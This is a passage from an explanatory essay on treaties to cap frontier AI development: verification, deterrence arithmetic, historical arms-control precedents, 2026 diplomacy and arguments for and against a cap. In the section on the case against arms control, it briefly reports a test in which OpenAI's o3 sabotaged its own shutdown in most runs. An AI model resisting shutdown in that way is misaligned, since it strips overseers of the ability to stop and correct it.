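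Giving many states an off-switch also makes mistakes more likely. If 27 countries, the number in the EU, each had a 1% chance per year of wrongly shutting down a harmless project, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.99^27, or about 24%. That risk may be tolerable if a mistaken shutdown lasts an afternoon and anyone can reverse it, but it would be far too high for sabotage or an air strike.

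## Whether enforcement could bind the United States and China

No outside power could force the United States or China to stop a training run. Both can veto Security Council measures against themselves, both have nuclear weapons, and together they control about 90% of the world's AI computing power. An agreement can bind them only if each would rather comply than cheat. Great powers have accepted limits on that basis before, mainly on warships and nuclear missiles.

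### What kept great powers to their agreements

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, and it stopped most battleship construction for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreign diplomats and newspapers could watch, so a government that saw a rival cheating had time to respond. Japan accepted its lower limit partly because the United States could easily have outbuilt it.

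Navies then competed by building cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers also exceeded the size limit. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw, and the limits ended in 1936. Japan later built two battleships of more than 60,000 tons each, although the treaty had allowed only 35,000.

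The United States and the Soviet Union added verification to their arms control treaties. From 1972 they counted each other's missiles by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Under the INF Treaty of 1987 they destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

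Neither side would have kept allowing these inspections if the other had refused them. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, which had no provision for suspension, but said it would respect the limits. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), contains no new limits or timetable.

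The United States and Russia could tolerate slow or imperfect detection of cheating on nuclear arms limits because cheating would have gained them little. If Russia had secretly added 100 warheads to its 1,550, it still couldn't have destroyed the American submarines at sea. A secret lead in AI might give a country a much larger advantage.

### When cheating pays

A government that weighs only costs and benefits will comply if

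p × L > G,

where p is the chance that others detect the violation in time to respond, L is what their response would cost the cheat, and G is what it would gain from cheating.

Suppose cheating is worth $200 billion to a government, and retaliation would cost it $500 billion through lost trade and a rival's resumed AI programme. The government will comply if the chance of detection is above 40%. If spies and inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a hidden project, and the project needs T months to break out, the chance of detecting it before then is p = 1 − 0.8^T.

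| Breakout time | Chance of detection in time | Expected cost of retaliation | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% | $466 billion | No |
| 3 months | 49% | $244 billion | No |
| 1 month | 20% | $100 billion | Yes |
| 3 days | 2% | $11 billion | Yes |

On these numbers, the agreement holds only if breakout takes at least ten weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than nine months on 10,000 H100s, which is slow enough, but only four weeks on 100,000. To deter a three-day breakout, the other side would have to threaten losses of about $9 trillion, nearly a third of the American economy, and few leaders would believe such a threat.

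Cheating is also harder to deter when it would bring a lasting lead. If being ahead is worth $20 billion a month and the rival catches up in ten months, cheating gains the $200 billion assumed above. If the lead lasts ten years, cheating gains $2.4 trillion, and even a 93% chance of detection deters it only if retaliation would cost the cheater nearly $2.6 trillion.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that reciprocity works only in a repeated game, where a state that cheats can expect to be punished later. With transformative AI, a single breach might give that state enough power to make punishment impossible. L would then be close to zero, and even certain detection after the breach would come too late to deter anyone.

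One proposal is for negotiators to consider where each major power would stand if the agreement collapsed. If the United States had dismantled its clusters and China had only switched its own off, China could restart within days, while the United States would have to rebuild. Each government therefore has a reason to keep its chips ready to use, but doing so would also let it cheat faster.

The gain from cheating, G, may also be negative. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability x that it will lose control of the system it builds. Then G = (1 − x)W − xD, where W is the value of winning and D is the damage if it loses control. If W is $2.4 trillion and D is ten times as much, G is negative once x exceeds about 9%. Such a government wouldn't want to build the system even if nobody were monitoring it.

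Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune that a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade was unacceptable, according to The Indian Express's *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. His figure suggests that a value of x around 9% is not far-fetched, although it isn't an estimate of x for any particular project. Fear alone may not be enough to make either government hold back. Each also has to believe that the other is afraid, because a government gains little safety by holding back if it expects its rival to build the system anyway.

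### Weapons that great powers gave up

Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties back to 1868 and find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits, but they could often rely on a great power for protection. The best-known agreements between great powers left each side with other means:

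| Treaty | What it limited | What the parties still had | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Cruisers, submarines and land-based aircraft | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The missiles themselves | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
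| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of certain ranges | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Up to 1,550 deployed warheads each | It expired in 2026 |

British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections because its signatories didn't think verification was possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that they signed anyway because violations wouldn't critically threaten their security. The United States likewise accepted limits on missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when the technology barely worked, and withdrew once it looked more promising.

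Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States and Russia admitted inspectors and together destroyed more than 60,000 tonnes of chemical agents. This may be a better precedent, but both countries kept their nuclear weapons, and gas had limited military value against a well-equipped army.

This claim is hard to disprove, because almost every weapon has some substitute and people can easily call a weapon unimportant after states have given it up. The nearest counterexample is probably the battleship, which most admirals in 1922 considered the core of naval power. Five governments largely stopped building battleships that year, though they kept most of their fleets and could soon compete in building other kinds of ships.

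A more capable general-purpose AI has no obvious substitute, but existing models would be a partial one if a cap left them running, especially if armies could also keep specialised systems for tasks such as recognising targets. If governments thought these were good enough for a while, they would give up less under a cap than under disarmament. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that an unprecedented technology might lead to unprecedented political arrangements.

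### A single international owner

Because great powers have resisted intrusive inspections, Emery-Xu and colleagues want governments to reconsider an idea from 1946. Under their "International Monopoly", one international body would control the chips or other resources needed to build the most advanced AI. Inspectors would mainly need to check that nobody was assembling enough hardware to compete, rather than work out what every national data centre was training.

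The model for an international AI authority is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American study on which Bernard Baruch based his plan for atomic energy. The report unanimously concluded that inspections alone could not provide security while nations remained rivals, and it predicted endless arguments over which uses of nuclear science were acceptable. An AI version of the authority Baruch proposed could control the supply of advanced chips and keep its training methods secret.

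States would need protection against the new body. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring digital keys from several governments for each training run. They think the United States and China would more readily share keys to a third party's cluster than to their own. The body could also build its data centre where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons.

A group of states might still capture the organisation and exclude others from its benefits. Poorer countries would have good reason to distrust it, and a rival might keep its own secret project. The United States and China would probably find a monopoly easier to verify than a cap but harder to accept, because they would have to give up control of their most valuable clusters. A monopoly also wouldn't satisfy people who want a halt unless its members agreed that the organisation should stop building more capable systems.

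Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a cap could make a race worse. If one developer pulls far ahead, others may give up, leaving the leader free to be careful. A cap keeps competitors close together, so several of them might be one breakthrough away from a decisive advantage. This would be a serious problem if the limit were set just below the dangerous level. MIRI's limit is much lower, which leaves a wider margin at first, but better training methods would use up that margin.

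### Government positions in 2026

Neither country has agreed to anything resembling a cap, and the American government rejects the idea outright. On 21 September 2026 the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a statement backed by 20 countries and the European Union. According to The Indian Express, the statement calls for AI to remain under human direction and control. It also calls on developers to test systems before release and admit independent evaluators, and on governments to build common safety standards and explore a new international institution.

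Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore supported the statement, but the United States, China and India did not. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) counts 22 countries supporting what appears to be the same declaration. The supporters have few of the world's frontier developers, and even they asked for much less than limits on training.

At the Security Council on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he also saw no reason to pause development and told other governments to regulate for their own people. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for frontier AI generally, so his rejection covered today's leading models as well as future ones.

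The administration is more willing to deal with China directly. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations that September, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the talks candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House announced that a new dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

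Describing the plan on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

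At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global AI rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control, but that China's account of their meeting described no specific safety mechanism. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled.

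On 20 November Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He also said American companies had to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

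China sounds much more open to international rules than the United States does. Its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and in July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. But this general support doesn't commit China to accepting a cap or letting American inspectors into its data centres.

The incident channel most resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit weapons, and the two governments did not sign their first treaty capping missiles until nine years later. A similar delay may be too long for an AI agreement.

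### The case against AI arms control

Some American analysts think their government is right to reject limits. Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that China would use an agreement to gain an advantage. They expect that American courts would make companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would help its own companies ignore it. They also say China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

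Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. They also cite Germany, which broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles. The Allies knew about the violations but lacked the will to punish them. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the middle section of their article, which includes the argument about verification.

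Their alternative is for the United States to deny chips, cloud access, software and expertise to China and its partners while developing AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control over key parts of the supply chain will last another five to ten years, and think good policy could make it last ten.

The Versailles example supports one part of their argument, that detection achieves nothing if nobody responds (L is zero in the condition above). But the victors imposed that treaty on Germany, so it is a poor guide to a bargain that both sides could leave. The Soviet record is more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, but destroyed its missiles under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty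 in 2014.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification overlooks things that are easier to check. An inspector who can't tell what a model will do may still be able to count chips and check for large training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* found that states could verify many AI agreements. Dodge and Hochberg themselves rely on controlling chips. They can reasonably say that stopping exports is easier than inspecting a rival's territory, but they also describe smuggling and rented computing power as large gaps in the existing controls.

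The argument about unequal sacrifice is stronger. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that it will be hard to compensate a country for giving up a big lead. The United States might need something else in return, such as unusually intrusive access to Chinese sites.

The deeper disagreement is about where the danger comes from. Denying China the technology and racing ahead makes sense if the danger comes mainly from China having powerful AI, but an American victory wouldn't remove the danger of building systems that nobody can control. Dodge and Hochberg report a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it was not explicitly told to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. They take such behaviour as a sign that controlling the spread of AI is very important. Their policy would restrict which countries have the systems but do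 little to make the American ones safer.

### Leaving the agreement and lifting the limits

Governments may hesitate to accept a cap if they don't know how it will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, reviews arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none specifies a condition for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for the withdrawal of dissatisfied members.

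A fixed end date for the cap is easy to verify, but developers would prepare for it, and the danger might be just as great on that day. Governments could instead wait for experts to agree that development was safe, but they may not trust the experts or agree with them about which risks matter. A long period without AI incidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident.

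Researchers could also set technical tests, such as requiring a capable model to resist every attempt to make it produce harmful output. In one public challenge that Finke describes, several testers found strategies within five days that defeated a system on all ten test cases. Another test might require researchers to explain a model's outputs from identifiable concepts inside it, which they can't yet do fully. Finke considers none of these conditions sufficient alone.

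Finke therefore recommends a cap that lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising it. The members would have to approve these conditions, which must cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they couldn't agree in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

Letting the cap expire by default favours whoever wants to resume. A government could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. Keeping the cap until members agreed to lift it would solve this, but one cautious government could then maintain it forever. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide, though the United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to it.

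Members could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened their interests. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips for a training run at the limit. Since the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

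Four months is a short notice period for withdrawal. A government with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP about four weeks after leaving, so the other members would have about five months from the notice to negotiate or restart their own projects. The stricter exit terms in MIRI's draft, which include twelve months' notice, are safer but give a great power more reason to refuse to join.

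Easy withdrawal gives a government less reason to cheat in secret, and open notice gives its rivals a warning that their spies might have missed. But leaving out a withdrawal clause wouldn't necessarily keep a great power in the treaty. The law of treaties allows a state to leave after certain fundamental and unforeseen changes, and Finke thinks a breakthrough by an outsider might qualify. A government may also stop cooperating with a treaty without using its withdrawal clause, as Russia did when it suspended New START.

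### One rule for the powerful

The United States and China might agree to limit other countries' AI development even if they won't limit their own. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider an arrangement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the most feasible option. A few powers would keep the most advanced AI, agree on norms for its use and stop others from acquiring it. The excluded countries would get access to some of its benefits.

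Such a regime would preserve the leading powers' advantage and need little inspection inside their borders. But Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that it would divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and would not be enough if the leading powers kept taking risks to outdo each other.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the permanent five as nuclear-weapon states and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. India has always called the treaty discriminatory and never joined. An AI regime on the same terms would give excluded countries a reason to build their own chips and help each other evade controls. The September statement by the 20 countries and the EU addresses part of this complaint by saying that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

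In their Shenzhen declaration, as Xinhua published it, China, Russia and the United States stressed the importance of state consent and warned the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. They would find it awkward to defend their own right to refuse outside authority while using the Security Council to impose limits on another country without its consent.

Exempting the great powers would also leave most of the danger in place. If AI could escape human control, a model trained in California or Hangzhou would be no safer than one trained in a smaller country. Enforcement would cover only the 10% of computing power outside the United States and China, so it would do much more to preserve their lead than to reduce the risk to the world.

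The nuclear powers eventually accepted some inspections at home. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement took effect thirteen years later and excluded sites important to national security. A similar agreement on AI could let the United States and China keep inspectors out of their most important data centres.
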